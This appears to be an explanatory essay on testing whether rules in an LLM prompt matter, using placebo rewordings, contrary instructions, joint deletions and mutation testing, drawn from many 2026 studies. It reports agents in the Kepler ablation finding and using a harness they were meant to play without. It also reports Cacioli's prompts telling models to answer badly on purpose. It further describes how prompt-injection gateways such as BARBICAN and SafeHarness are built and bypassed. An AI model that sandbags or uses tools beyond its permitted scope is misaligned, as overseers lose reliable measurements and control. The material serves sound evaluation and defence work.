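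The reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions about people, is less convincing. In 70 scenarios, Yang and colleagues compared a white, 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles. Describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds of answering "yes" by an average of 1.00, yet none of the 14 contrasts passed the comparison with a paraphrase. But these tests measure how far the outputs move, regardless of direction. Paraphrases that raise the log-odds in half the scenarios and lower them in the other half could match a change of race that raises them in most scenarios, so the tests could miss a consistent bias.

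### Can the method still find real effects?

A test with too strict a baseline would miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues ran controls. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more often than with the paraphrase. For the negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no excess change and the fifth was marginal (*p* = 0.046). In simulations with no true effect, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.3%, close to the intended 5%.

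An 84-point excess is an easy target, as a reversed routing rule usually is. A third check used a subtler effect that earlier research gave them reason to expect, the association of men with higher-status jobs. They gave two Qwen models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They then swapped the gender in each biography and fitted

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

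Here Δ is the change in the log-odds of "professor," *d* is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is the remaining variation. The estimate of β was about −0.5, so changing a biography from male to female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. In the larger model, the gender swap's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than the paraphrase's, because most answers were far from the decision boundary. Measuring the direction of the change revealed a consistent bias that changed hardly any answers.

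This is good evidence that the method can find small effects, but the experiment used almost 45 times as many texts as the MedPerturb reanalysis. If one scales the reported results for the Jensen–Shannon divergence down to 100 biographies, an effect of this size would reach *p* < 0.05 only about a quarter to a third of the time, even before correction for multiple tests. The medical results therefore do not rule out small effects of gender. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the limited power and interpret a null result as "indistinguishable from a paraphrase" rather than as the absence of an effect. They add that a paraphrase can slightly alter a patient's story, which would make the baseline too large and the test too likely to miss real effects.

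### Random rules for a coding agent

All these experiments edited the case given to the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested instruction files, which are closer to the support team's problem. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They first ran the agent on every issue three times without rules and kept the 58 issues it solved once or twice. They then ran each of the 58 once under each of eight conditions.

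| Rules given to the agent | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Curated best practices | 63.8% |
| Three random files from the community | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
| Popular files with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Rules for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Files originally written for Claude Code | 56.9% |

The curated rules and the random files both produced a gain of 13.8 points over no rules. Anyone who compared the curated rules only with no rules would credit the gain to the advice in them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the presence of instructions makes the agent work more carefully, regardless of their content.

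The data are too limited to establish this. None of the seven comparisons with the baseline was significant on its own. With the random files, 12 issues changed from unsolved to solved and 4 changed the other way (*p* = 0.077). Zhang and colleagues base the claim that rules help on all seven conditions beating the baseline (sign test, *p* = 0.008). But that test assumes the comparisons are independent, and all seven used the same 58 baseline runs. If the agent happened to do badly in those runs, every condition would look better by comparison.

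That may be what happened. In a second experiment on the same number of issues, the agent solved an average of 60.3% without any rules over three sets of runs. The curated and random files beat that figure by only 3.5 points, and four of the other five conditions fell below it. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two baselines to run-to-run variation. Their experiment gives no evidence that curated rules beat random ones, and only weak evidence that either kind helps.

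They also removed rules one at a time from a curated set of 18. With the full set, the agent solved 65.7% of 35 issues. Removing any one of three rules lowered this rate by more than 5 points, and removing any one of four others raised it by more than 5 points. Removing any of the other 11 made less difference. The three useful rules were all prohibitions, such as not refactoring unrelated code, and the four harmful ones were all positive directions, such as following the existing code style. This result is the basis for the paper's title and its advice to prefer prohibitions.

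A placebo would have been especially useful here, because a 5-point change on 35 issues is a net change of only two issues. When Zhang and colleagues reran 17 issues that the agent normally solved, it failed about 12% of them. If 12% of the 35 issues changed at random, in either direction, two runs with identical prompts would differ by at least two issues about 45% of the time. About eight of the 18 removals would then cross the 5-point threshold even if no rule had any effect, and seven actually crossed it. The estimate is rough, partly because all 18 removals share one comparison run, but by this estimate, noise alone would produce effects in both directions in an experiment of this size.

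The rule against refactoring is the best candidate for a real effect. Removing it lost seven issues and gained none (*p* = 0.016), though Zhang and colleagues say that this result would not remain significant after a strict correction for 18 tests. The contrast between prohibitions and directions is significant with the 5-point threshold (*p* = 0.029) but not in a test without a threshold (*p* ≈ 0.13). Rewording several of the 18 rules without changing their meaning, and running each version on the same issues, would have measured how much the results change after a harmless edit.

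### Separating a rule's content from its presence

Deleting a rule removes its content, but it also shortens the prompt and changes what stands next to what. A neutral sentence of the same length, put in the rule's place, can separate these effects. Let *q* be the rate of correct routing with the original rule (*R*), with the neutral sentence (*N*) and with nothing in that place (∅). Then

$$q_R - q_\varnothing = (q_R - q_N) + (q_N - q_\varnothing)$$

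The first bracket is the effect of what the rule says, and the second is the effect of having a sentence there at all. If the three rates were 95%, 93% and 88%, only 2 of the 7 points would come from the instruction to use the billing queue.

A team that only wants to know whether it can delete the line can use the total loss of 7 points. The breakdown matters when the team wants to explain the loss or predict the effect of the next edit. If most of the loss comes from disturbing the text, keeping the line will not protect the agent from other changes to the prompt.

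### Writing a placebo edit

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) has a good example of a neutral sentence. The researchers tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't there. Their placebo, of about the same length, only asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. Both sound like instructions, but the placebo has nothing to do with correlations.

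Paraphrases need checking because a careless one can change the request. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose what to protect in an emergency, had two judges screen every paraphrase and discarded any that either judge rejected. The researchers also read 50 of the paraphrases and found no changes of meaning. Across 262 matched prompts, none of the four models shifted reliably. *Brittlebench* (2026) used a language model as the judge and added three human experts for the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted words.

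A placebo can have an effect of its own, even when it is the same length as the text it replaces. To test whether a personality profile in the prompt had any effect, *PsyAgent* (2026) replaced it with mismatched material, keeping the average length at 514 tokens, and warns that the substitute may have given the model contradictory cues. If so, the substitute would act partly as a contrary instruction, and the comparison would exaggerate the value of the original profile.

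*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) had a different problem with its placebo. It found that a model did worse when it read several candidate solutions to a problem than when it solved the problem afresh. The placebo, which showed the model solutions to unrelated problems, reproduced much of the loss. The model may have been copying, since 104 of the 192 wrong answers under the placebo matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. The loss may therefore not be due to the length of the prompt. For the same reason, a neutral sentence for the refund rule should not name any queue, as in "The support desk opens at nine."

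One harmless edit is rarely enough, because its result may depend on its particular wording, and repeating the same wording can't rule that out. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared how often emotional and plain objections make models abandon an answer. In earlier work, the same researchers had found their largest effect, an odds ratio of 4.0, in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. That effect disappeared when they averaged over five paraphrases of each kind of objection.

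If a deletion were no different from a harmless rewording, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the edits, so with *k* rewordings it would cause the largest fall with probability 1/(*k* + 1). With five rewordings, that is about 17%. A test at the conventional 5% level needs 19. A team with fewer can still see whether the deletion causes a much larger fall than any of the rewordings.

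### Reading the contrary instruction against the placebo

A placebo edit guards against false alarms, but it can't replace the positive control. If the edited text never reaches the model, neither the placebo nor the deletion will have any effect, and the team will still see the placebo result it hoped for. Prism's study had a placebo but no positive control, which left its finding of no change in some doubt.

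A positive control without a placebo can also mislead. The invented figures below describe an agent whose routing becomes erratic whenever anyone edits the refund line.

| Version of the prompt | Billing queue | General queue | Other queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Reworded rule | 74% | 7% | 19% |
| "Send refund requests to the general queue" | 70% | 6% | 24% |

A team that recorded only the share of refunds sent to billing would see it fall 25 points under the contrary rule and conclude that the control had passed. But harmless rewording lowered the share by 21 points, and hardly any refunds went to the destination the contrary rule specified. These results show that the edit reached the model and that the scorer can register a change, but not that the experiment can detect a response to the rule's meaning, which is what the team hopes to rule out when it deletes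 the rule.

So the control should pass only if the change exceeds what the placebos produce and goes in the predicted direction. Let *g* be the share of refunds sent to the general queue, under the contrary rule (*C*), the original rule (0) and each harmless rewording (*k*). The condition is

$$g_C - g_0 > \max_k |g_k - g_0|$$

by a margin larger than sampling error. The erratic agent fails, since the contrary rule raised the share by 5 points and the rewording by 6. An agent that sent 86% of refunds to the general queue under the contrary rule would pass easily. The direction adds information for the reason that the biographies illustrate: a disturbance of the wording tends to scatter answers, while a response to content moves them consistently one way.

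When the control fully reverses the instruction and the agent behaves consistently, a placebo edit will seldom change the conclusion, because few rewordings shift routing by close to 85 points. Placebo edits matter more for weaker controls. A contrary rule that applies to one refund in twenty should shift the average by about 4 points, and harmless rewordings could plausibly shift it by 2. A team that relies on such a control therefore needs several placebo edits, each with as many runs as the control.

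## Whether a response to contradiction says anything about deletion

Suppose that, over many runs, a contrary rule changes a model's behaviour in the predicted direction by far more than any placebo edit does. The tester has learned that the model obeys a rule in that place. Only deleting the original rule directly tests whether the model needs it.

Let *q* be the success rate with the original rule (*R*), with the contrary rule (*C*) and with no rule in that place (∅). Then

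$$q_R - q_C = (q_R - q_\varnothing) + (q_\varnothing - q_C)$$

So the effect of reversing a rule is the effect of deleting it plus the effect of then adding a contrary rule. The total can be large even when deletion has no effect. In the refund example, adding the contrary rule accounted for 82.5 of the 85 points.

### Four ways a model can respond

A support agent's prompt might contain the line "Reply in the customer's language." The test customers write in Spanish, and the contrary rule is "Always reply in English." If both the deletion and the contrary rule reach the model, and the scorer identifies languages correctly, four patterns of results are possible.

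| Deletion changes behaviour | Reversal changes behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model follows the rule, and nothing else fully produces the behaviour |
| No | Yes | The model would follow a rule here, but a default or another passage already produces the behaviour |
| Yes | No | The model needs the rule but will not follow its opposite |
| No | No | The model ignores this kind of rule, or something else overrides both versions |

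The language rule probably belongs in the second row. Most chat models answer a Spanish message in Spanish without being told to, so deleting the rule changes nothing, but they usually switch to English when asked. This pattern is probably common in prompts for capable models, because people often write down what the model would have done anyway.

In the third row, the positive control fails even though the rule matters and the test works. Suppose the rule is "Confirm the customer's identity before changing an address." Without it, the agent sometimes skips the check. But a model trained to be careful with personal data may keep asking for confirmation even when the prompt tells it not to. A team that trusted the control completely would then throw away a sound experiment.

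### Redundant rather than inert

When reversing a rule changes the model's behaviour but deleting it does not, this suggests that the rule is redundant in these scenarios, meaning that something else produces the behaviour with or without it. The reversal is evidence against the rule being inert, meaning that the model ignores it, because the model did respond to a rule in the same place.

Whether a team calls a line inert or redundant affects what it does next. An inert line uses a few tokens and does little other harm, but a redundant one can do damage when it goes out of date. If the company closes its billing queue and nobody updates the prompt, the agent may keep sending refunds there, even though it never needed the rule to find the queue. If the agent responds strongly when a redundant rule is reversed, that can therefore be a reason to delete the rule rather than keep it as a precaution.

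On the other hand, a redundant rule may become necessary again when the prompt, the model or the customers change. Someone who has labelled the rule inert has no reason to expect this.

### Removing overlapping rules together

Deleting one rule at a time can't show whether the behaviour comes from the model's defaults or from another passage. Suppose the same prompt contains a style guide that also tells the agent to match the customer's language. The invented figures below give the share of replies in the right language for two agents.

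| Version of the prompt | Agent that relies on the prompt | Agent with a suitable default |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages | 96% | 96% |
| Without the rule | 95% | 95% |
| Without the style-guide line | 95% | 95% |
| Without either | 60% | 95% |

The single deletions give identical results for the two agents. Only the version without either passage shows that the first agent needs one of them. If *L* is the loss from a deletion, the interaction between passages *A* and *B* is

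$$I = L_{AB} - (L_A + L_B)$$

If the two effects are additive, *I* is zero. For the first agent it is 36 − (1 + 1) = 34 points, which indicates that the passages overlap. A negative value can mean that the passages depend on each other, as when one defines a term and the other uses it, so that deleting either one has the same effect as deleting both.

In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a joint removal of this kind on a security prompt. A commercial scanner had flagged 91 possible vulnerabilities in two deliberately insecure web applications; 70 were real and 21 were false alarms. The language model GLM-4 then confirmed or dismissed each one. Its prompt had five removable passages: a guide to the page layout, advice on where to find evidence, a checklist against unsupported conclusions, a warning about misleading text, and instructions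 for unusual error responses.

The counts below follow from the percentages that Sun and colleagues report.

| Passages removed | False alarms dismissed (of 21) | Real vulnerabilities dismissed (of 70) | Total dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Page guide | 11 | 20 | 31 |
| Evidence advice | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| Warning | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Page guide, evidence advice and warning | 7 | 12 | 19 |
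| Checklist | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Error-response instructions | 5 | 11 | 16 |

Removing just one of the page guide, the evidence advice or the warning made the model dismiss more cases. If these effects added up, removing all three would have raised the number of dismissals from 26 to 40, but it fell to 19. A maintainer who wanted the model to dismiss more false alarms and had seen only the single deletions might have removed all three and got the opposite result.

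This result shows that the effects of single deletions may not predict the effect of a joint deletion, or even its direction, so a team that plans to delete three rules should test the prompt without all three. The result isn't a clear example of redundancy, in which each single deletion would have had little effect and the joint deletion a large one.

The evidence is thin because the sample is small. Each false alarm accounts for 4.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the share dismissed under the full prompt runs from 19% to 76%. The difference between 10 and 7 false alarms could not be significant in a paired test, whatever the individual results were. If exactly three decisions changed, all in the same direction, the exact test would give *p* = 0.25, and any changes in the other direction would raise it. Three repeats of the experiment gave identical figures for false alarms,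 so randomness in the model's answers is an unlikely explanation. But Sun and colleagues ran no placebo edits, so the model may have been reacting partly to a shorter or differently worded prompt.

Sun and colleagues also claim that the checklist acts as a safety net for the error-response instructions, but they did not test this by running a prompt without either passage. Their results don't fit the claim well, since removing the error-response instructions led to five fewer dismissals of false alarms even with the checklist still in place.

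The error-response instructions show that a rule's value can depend on the test scenarios. Sun and colleagues wrote them for an error that WebGoat, one of the two applications, returns when a lesson has not been set up. Without the instructions, the model dismissed none of WebGoat's five false alarms. If the test suite had been built only from the other application, the instructions would have had much less chance to affect the results.

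Even testing every pair of rules takes many runs, since the 39 instructions in the median file make 741 pairs. The team can use fewer runs by removing everything that bears on one behaviour, such as the reply language. If the behaviour persists, the model probably does it by default in these scenarios. If it doesn't, the team can restore one passage at a time to see which are enough on their own.

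### What counts as removal

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) shows that treating deletion as a single, well-defined edit can be misleading, although its subject is a component of a software system rather than a line in a prompt. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's research group had built the system, BARBICAN, a gateway that screens inputs to AI agents' tools for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Checks that need little computation settle the clear cases, and a small classifier judges the doubtful ones. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the classifier.

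Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed the classifier in three ways. They also left it running but replaced its answers with a constant, which is the closest equivalent to a contrary instruction.

| Change to the classifier | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Removed, with doubtful inputs passed on as allowed | 674 |
| Removed, with doubtful inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Removed, with the gateway's own fallback in its place | 12 |
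| Always answers "malicious" | 12 |
| Always answers "benign" | 140 |

The number of changes differed by a factor of 56 across the three removals. BARBICAN normally blocks a doubtful input that nobody has cleared. The first removal marked these inputs as allowed, which bypassed this safeguard. Most of the 674 changes came from this side effect rather than from the loss of the classifier's judgement.

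Between them, the two constants changed 152 decisions, the most that any set of answers from the classifier could have changed. All 152 inputs were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could do no better in this position than one that always answered "malicious." Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one changed only 16 decisions, but using the stronger one at an earlier stage, where it helped decide which inputs counted as doubtful, changed 1,015.

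Deletion can have a larger effect than reversal, even though reversal seems more drastic. Here, removing the classifier changed over four times as many decisions as both constants combined. The same can happen with a prompt, because an agent without a routing rule may ask the customer a question or invent a queue, which neither the rule nor its opposite would have led it to do.

The ratio between the two effects also varies. In a simulated gateway built from public classifiers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş varied how many doubtful inputs a "benign" answer could release. Removal changed more than nine times as many decisions as substitution when the answer could release only a tenth of these inputs, but only 0.24 to 0.68 times as many when it could release all of them.

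Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also found a design in which removal would have an effect but reversal would not. In SafeHarness, a defence built by another group, a language model examines an input only after a pattern match has flagged it. SafeHarness's own ablation deletes the pattern match and the model together, which removes the flags, whereas reversing the model's verdict would leave every flag in place. The researchers established this by reading the code rather than running the whole system, and they note that the model also rewrites the text passed to the agent, which might have other effects.

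These results come mainly from one gateway that the researchers' own group built. A classifier also differs from a written rule because software can force its answer to be "benign," whereas a contrary instruction works only if the model complies. The warning about removal still applies to written rules. A tester who deletes rule 4 from a numbered list might renumber the list, leave a gap, or overlook a later line that says "except as in rule 4," and these edits may have different effects. For 16 of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed, researchers measured the contribution of components by removing or isolating them, but they fully stated what happened to a removed component's inputs for only one defence.

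Between deletion and reversal, a tester can also replace a rule with something weaker. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, used such edits to prepare training data for models that should follow useful instructions in a document and ignore malicious ones. They wanted only examples in which the useful instruction affected the answer, so they made four altered versions of each document:

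- one without the instruction
- one with a sentence in its place saying that the sentence was only background
- one with a sentence saying that the model could treat the note as an optional suggestion
- one with a sentence saying that the note was related context but did not define the required workflow

A language model then compared the outputs with the original example and gave a single score from 1 to 5 for how necessary the instruction was. The researchers kept only the 71.6% of examples that scored 5. So more than a quarter of the instructions scored below 5, although the researchers had written them to affect the answer.

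The wording in the paper's appendix shows that all four edits remove what the original instruction said, so they don't form a scale from deletion to mild encouragement. "You may optionally consider this note" suggests very little when the note no longer contains any advice. The three replacement sentences are closer to placebo edits than to weaker versions of the rule.

A real scale would keep the rule's content and reduce its force. The language rule could become "You may reply in the customer's language if that seems useful," or "Our customers speak several languages." If the agent behaves the same with the last version as with the original rule, but worse when the rule is deleted, it needs the information but not the command.

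Shi and colleagues report no results for the individual edits, so their data can't show whether the model responded differently to a missing instruction than to a neutral sentence. They also requested all four outputs in a single call, so the model could see the versions side by side. A prompt tester should run each version separately.

### When the model ignores the contrary instruction

If reversing a rule doesn't change a model's behavior, the model may not follow rules of that kind. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, for example, a GPT-4o agent that helped young adults reflect on their careers challenged them in 1.2% of its turns when its prompt included an instruction to do so and in 1.1% when it didn't.

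Suppose a team tested a rule such as "Support whatever the user decides" and used an instruction to challenge the user as its opposite. This evidence suggests that the control might well fail even if the edit reached the model and the scorer worked. The original rule might also have no effect, since it too concerns manner, and it would then be correct to call it inert.

The agent followed some rules that a program can check but broke others. With a cap of two sentences per reply, 72% of its replies were short enough, compared with 24% under a vaguer instruction to avoid long responses. Another prompt told it to ask one question at a time, but it combined several questions in 39% of its turns, about as often as under the prompt without that rule (42%). The same prompt required at least 15 user responses per session, and only 7% of sessions reached that number. So even when a program can check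 the contrary rule, the team has to confirm that the model obeys it.

One study also recruited students and the other a national online sample, so the prompts may not explain every difference. The figures for challenge are less certain than the others because two human coders agreed poorly on what counted as a challenge (a kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the language model that labelled all the conversations agreed well with the coders on the examples where they agreed with each other (0.85), so it could probably recognise clear cases.

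The team can test the scorer without relying on the agent's obedience by writing some replies that challenge the user and some that don't, then checking whether the scorer tells them apart. If it does, and the saved prompt contains the contrary instruction, the original control most likely failed because the agent ignored the instruction.

Compliance can also fade during a conversation. Early in a session, 82% of the agent's replies met the two-sentence cap, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. A contrary rule that passes easily on one-message scenarios may therefore be much weaker in the long conversations the team cares about.

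### When the score changes for another reason

The opposite problem is a contrary instruction that changes the score without the model following it. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) gave two small Llama models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options labelled A to J, then repeated the questions with various instructions to do badly. One was a plain, one-step inversion. Another told the models to first find the answer most likely to be correct, then choose a different one.

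| Instruction | Correct answers, Llama-3-8B | Most common letter, Llama-3-8B | Correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Most common letter, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | 14.4% | 40.8% | 15.1% |
| One-step inversion | 13.5% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 28.7% |
| Find the answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 99.9% | 12.8% | 87.4% |

Under the two-step instruction, Llama-3-8B chose option I for nearly every question. Both models also chose I every time when Cacioli gave them only the answer format and no question. A question's difficulty barely affected whether the models got it right under the two-step instruction, so they were probably no longer using the questions at all. Judged by accuracy alone, the instruction would still look like an excellent positive control.

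Llama-3-8B scored 9.9%, but it would have scored lower if it had followed the instruction. Its preferred answer is wrong 61.6% of the time, so if it always avoided that answer and picked at random from the other nine, it would be right about 6.8% of the time (0.616 ÷ 9). Choosing the same letter every time would score almost exactly 9.9%.

As with the agent whose routing became erratic after any edit, the fall is not evidence that the model responded to the rule's meaning. Deleting an ordinary rule is also unlikely to make a model stop reading the questions, so we can infer little from the fall about what deletion would do.

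Cacioli tested only one two-step instruction, on compressed versions of two small models that always gave their most probable answer. Larger models may follow it without difficulty. Answers clustered on one letter much less under the one-step inversion, which is a reason to keep contrary rules simple. Testers who record the answers themselves, like the queue names in the refund example, can also check that the answers still vary with the scenario.

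### Whether reversal predicts deletion

A team might hope to find the rules that matter in fewer runs by reversing each rule instead of deleting it. Reversing a rule often has a large effect, which a few runs can detect, whereas detecting the effect of a deletion may take hundreds. This approach works only if the rules with the largest effects when reversed also have the largest effects when deleted.

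To find out, researchers would have to delete and reverse each of many rules in the same prompt, with the same model, scenarios and scorer, and compare the two effects across rules. They should include some rules that duplicate each other, some that match the model's defaults and some about manner, because the two effects are likely to differ for these rules. They should then check whether the relationship holds for new rules and models.

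They would also need two separate batches of runs under the original prompt for each rule. If both effects were measured against the same batch, an unusually high or low success rate in that batch would shift both effects in the same direction. With equal numbers of runs, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 even if neither edit had any effect on any rule.

Finally, reversal should be tested against a simpler predictor of redundancy, such as whether the rest of the prompt already mentions what the rule demands. In the coding-agent study described earlier, compliance was much higher when the prompt contained such a mention, even before the rule was added. If a text search identifies redundant rules as well as reversal does, there is little reason to use reversal to find them.

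The evidence so far falls well short of this. Sun and colleagues deleted passages but did not reverse them, Shi and colleagues deleted or neutralised instructions, and Cacioli tested contrary instructions without a deletion. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* compared two whole prompts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared removal with substitution on the same component, but that component was a classifier, and the ratio between the two effects varied widely with the system's design.

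If someone runs the study, a weak response to reversal will probably be more informative than a strong one, because a model may obey a reversed rule whether or not it needs the original. A model that ignores the reversed rule has probably been ignoring the original too, except in cases like the identity check, where it refuses to do the opposite.

A team could try this on its own prompt. For a file with 39 instructions, it would run four batches of 40 for each instruction: two under the original prompt, one with the instruction deleted and one with it reversed. That makes 6,240 runs. The earlier calculations showed that 40 runs can reliably detect only a fall of about 22 points or more for any one instruction, so the team could look for a broad pattern across the file but should not use these runs to decide which individual instructions to delete.

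## Choosing controls for a language-model evaluation

A team that wants to delete one rule doesn't need a study of that size. It needs a few well-chosen controls and enough runs to measure the deletion. A good positive control meets five conditions:

- The tester can confirm its effect without relying on the score that the control is meant to check.
- It takes the same path through the software as the deletion.
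- It acts on the same outcome in the same scenarios.
- The tester sets its expected direction and pass mark before running it.
- It is safe to run.

### Meeting the five conditions

Reading the replies is the simplest way to confirm that a contrary rule had an effect. Evidence from another model is weaker, because models differ in which rules they follow.

Replacing the rule in place ensures that the control changes the same part of the prompt as the deletion. But an agent that can open files may still find the deleted text elsewhere, and the control won't reveal this. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that improve machine-learning programs by trial and error. To learn how much a record of past trials helped the agents, the researchers removed it from the prompt. They also blocked access to the files containing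 the record, because in a run where it was available, 57.9% of the shell commands they could parse had accessed those files.

*Kepler* (2026), a report on an AI system for the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, describes an ablation in which six agents were supposed to play without the system's harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. The researchers left the harness on the disk without blocking access to it, and all six agents found its tools and used them between 92 and 9,148 times each. The researchers withdrew their published claim that the harness had a net advantage of roughly zero and now call its contribution unmeasured.

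A contrary instruction could miss a surviving copy of the deleted text. Suppose the refund rule is also in a file. An agent whose prompt names the general queue may obey without opening the file, while an agent with no rule in its prompt may look for guidance and find the copy. The control then passes even though agents in the deletion runs can still read the rule. The tester should therefore search the transcripts of those runs for the deleted text.

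A control on a different outcome is also a poor substitute. If the team reverses the reply-language rule and the agent switches to English, prompt edits evidently reach the model. But the test suite may still contain no refund requests, or the scorer may be unable to tell one queue from another.

Listing the scenarios that a control should not affect helps a team spot noise. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports ten ablations of a robot's memory system on the same 16 tasks. Removing the robot's memory of the route lowered its success rate by 90 and 46 points on two tasks that depend on that memory. Tasks that don't use the removed part served as negative controls. The largest change among them was a fall of 16 points on a task in which the robot never stores a route, so losing that memory can't have caused it. A change in the results for password requests after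 the team reverses the refund rule would also suggest noise.

In *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), the researchers settled all the edits before they saw any new validation or test results. They tested two paragraphs of instructions by keeping or removing each one, which gave four versions. A fifth version gave each type of task the guidance written for another type, and a sixth used neutral symbols. Before every request, the software checked that the neutral prompt had exactly as many tokens as the original. Swapping in another task's guidance is a practical way to contradict a long passage that has no obvious opposite, although its effect is harder to predict than that of a reversed rule.

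Even written analysis plans often change. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* had one by 1 September 2026, which included the result that would make the researchers withdraw their main claim. After the first results, they changed the analysis in seven ways, and the measured difference rose from 39 to 45 percentage points. The paper lists every change, so readers can take the changes into account.

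Because a contrary rule is a deliberate fault, the team should test it only in an environment with invented customers and no connection to real queues or payments. The team should also make sure that nobody can deploy the altered prompt by mistake.

### Vacuous passes

A test can pass even though the behaviour it was meant to check never had a chance to occur. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a vacuous pass in *Doc2Harness* and use positive controls to catch it. Their benchmark measures how well language models can write a harness for a coding agent from a specification that merges the features of twelve existing harnesses. Nineteen models each built three harnesses, and the researchers ran every harness through 328 test cases. GPT-6 Astra's harnesses passed 53.05% of the cases on average, and the weakest model's passed 27.44%.

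In these tests, a script replaces the language model and sends the harness a fixed series of responses. The researchers look for effects in four places, which they call channels: the harness's requests to the model, the files on disk, the program's exit code, and its printed output.

One test uses a symbolic link (symlink), which is a file that points to another file. The specification forbids the harness's file tools from reaching outside the project folder. The script tells the harness to read a symlink that points to a file outside the folder, and the test passes if the contents of that file don't appear in the requests to the model. A harness that blocks the read will pass, but so will one whose read tool can't read any file.

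Ge and colleagues use three classes of control to rule out such passes. Each keeps the test's scenario and prepared files and changes only the input or how the harness reaches it. All three have a counterpart in a prompt ablation.

| Control | In the symlink test | In the refund ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Read an ordinary file and check that its contents reach the requests to the model | Have a script choose the general queue and check that the records show it |
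| Same form | Open the same symlink through the command line, which the restriction doesn't cover, and check that the outside file is readable | Keep the same refund request, tell the agent directly to use the general queue, and check that it can |
| Reverse | Read a symlink that points inside the folder and check that its contents appear | Send a password request and check that it doesn't go to billing |

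In the refund ablation, a failed channel control means the records would show "billing" whatever the agent did. If the same-form control fails, the test environment may lack a general queue, so refunds would reach billing under any prompt. A failed reverse control suggests that the agent sends everything to billing and could get its perfect score on refunds without recognising them.

One control can sometimes make another unnecessary. Reading a symlink inside the folder also shows that file contents can reach the requests, so Ge and colleagues don't run a separate channel control for the symlink test. Similarly, if refunds go to the general queue under the contrary instruction, the team doesn't need to check separately that the agent can use that queue and that the records can show it. The team still needs the password request, because an agent might send everything to whichever queue its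 prompt mentions.

Of the 328 test cases, 130 have at least one positive control. Of those, 15 have two and one has three. Tests that share a precondition also share a control, and the most widely used control covers six tests. The paper's main results don't include the number of passes that the controls overturned, which would have shown how common vacuous passes are.

When a control fails, Ge and colleagues count the tests that depend on it as failed. That is reasonable for their benchmark, since a harness that can't read files is defective. In a prompt ablation, a failed control usually means a problem with the experiment rather than the rule, so the team should record the result as inconclusive.

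The scripted model also makes these controls easier to judge because it always gives the same responses, so Ge and colleagues could run each test once. With a real model, a prompt tester has to run each test several times and set the pass mark as a rate.

### Reversing every rule

A passed control for the refund rule doesn't show that the suite can detect changes to other rules. The suite may, for example, contain no test of the reply-language rule. Mutation testing addresses a similar problem in ordinary software. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs*, describe the aim of program testing as finding a limited set of inputs from which testers can infer that a non-pathological program is correct on all inputs. In mutation testing, testers plant faults in the program and judge the set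 of inputs by which faults it exposes.

The tester makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. Suppose the original calculates *a* + *b* and a mutant calculates *a* − *b*. A test with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0 gives 5 for both, so the mutant survives. With *b* = 2, the original gives 7 and the mutant gives 3, so the test "kills" the mutant. Some changes make no difference on any input, and no test can kill those mutants. If *M* is the number of mutants, *E* the number of these equivalent ones and *K* the number killed, then

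$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{K}{M - E}$$

A simpler measure is coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. But as *MIST-RL* (2026) points out, running a line doesn't guarantee that a test checks its result. Similarly, a suite that includes a refund request covers the refund rule, but a scorer that accepts any valid queue name would not detect a breach of that rule.

To apply the method to a prompt, the team reverses one rule at a time, runs the relevant scenarios and reports the share of reversals that the suite detects. For example, if the suite detects eight of 12 reversals, or 67%, the team reads the replies for the other four. It might find that two of the rules don't apply in any scenario, that the scorer missed an obvious change in the third case, and that the agent ignored the reversed rule in the fourth.

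New scenarios and a better scorer could fix the first three problems. The ignored reversal resembles an equivalent mutant, because the model's behaviour didn't change and the suite had nothing to detect. Leaving it out raises the share to eight of 11, or 73%. The team should report both figures, since it would be easy to explain away any missed reversal by saying that the model ignored it.

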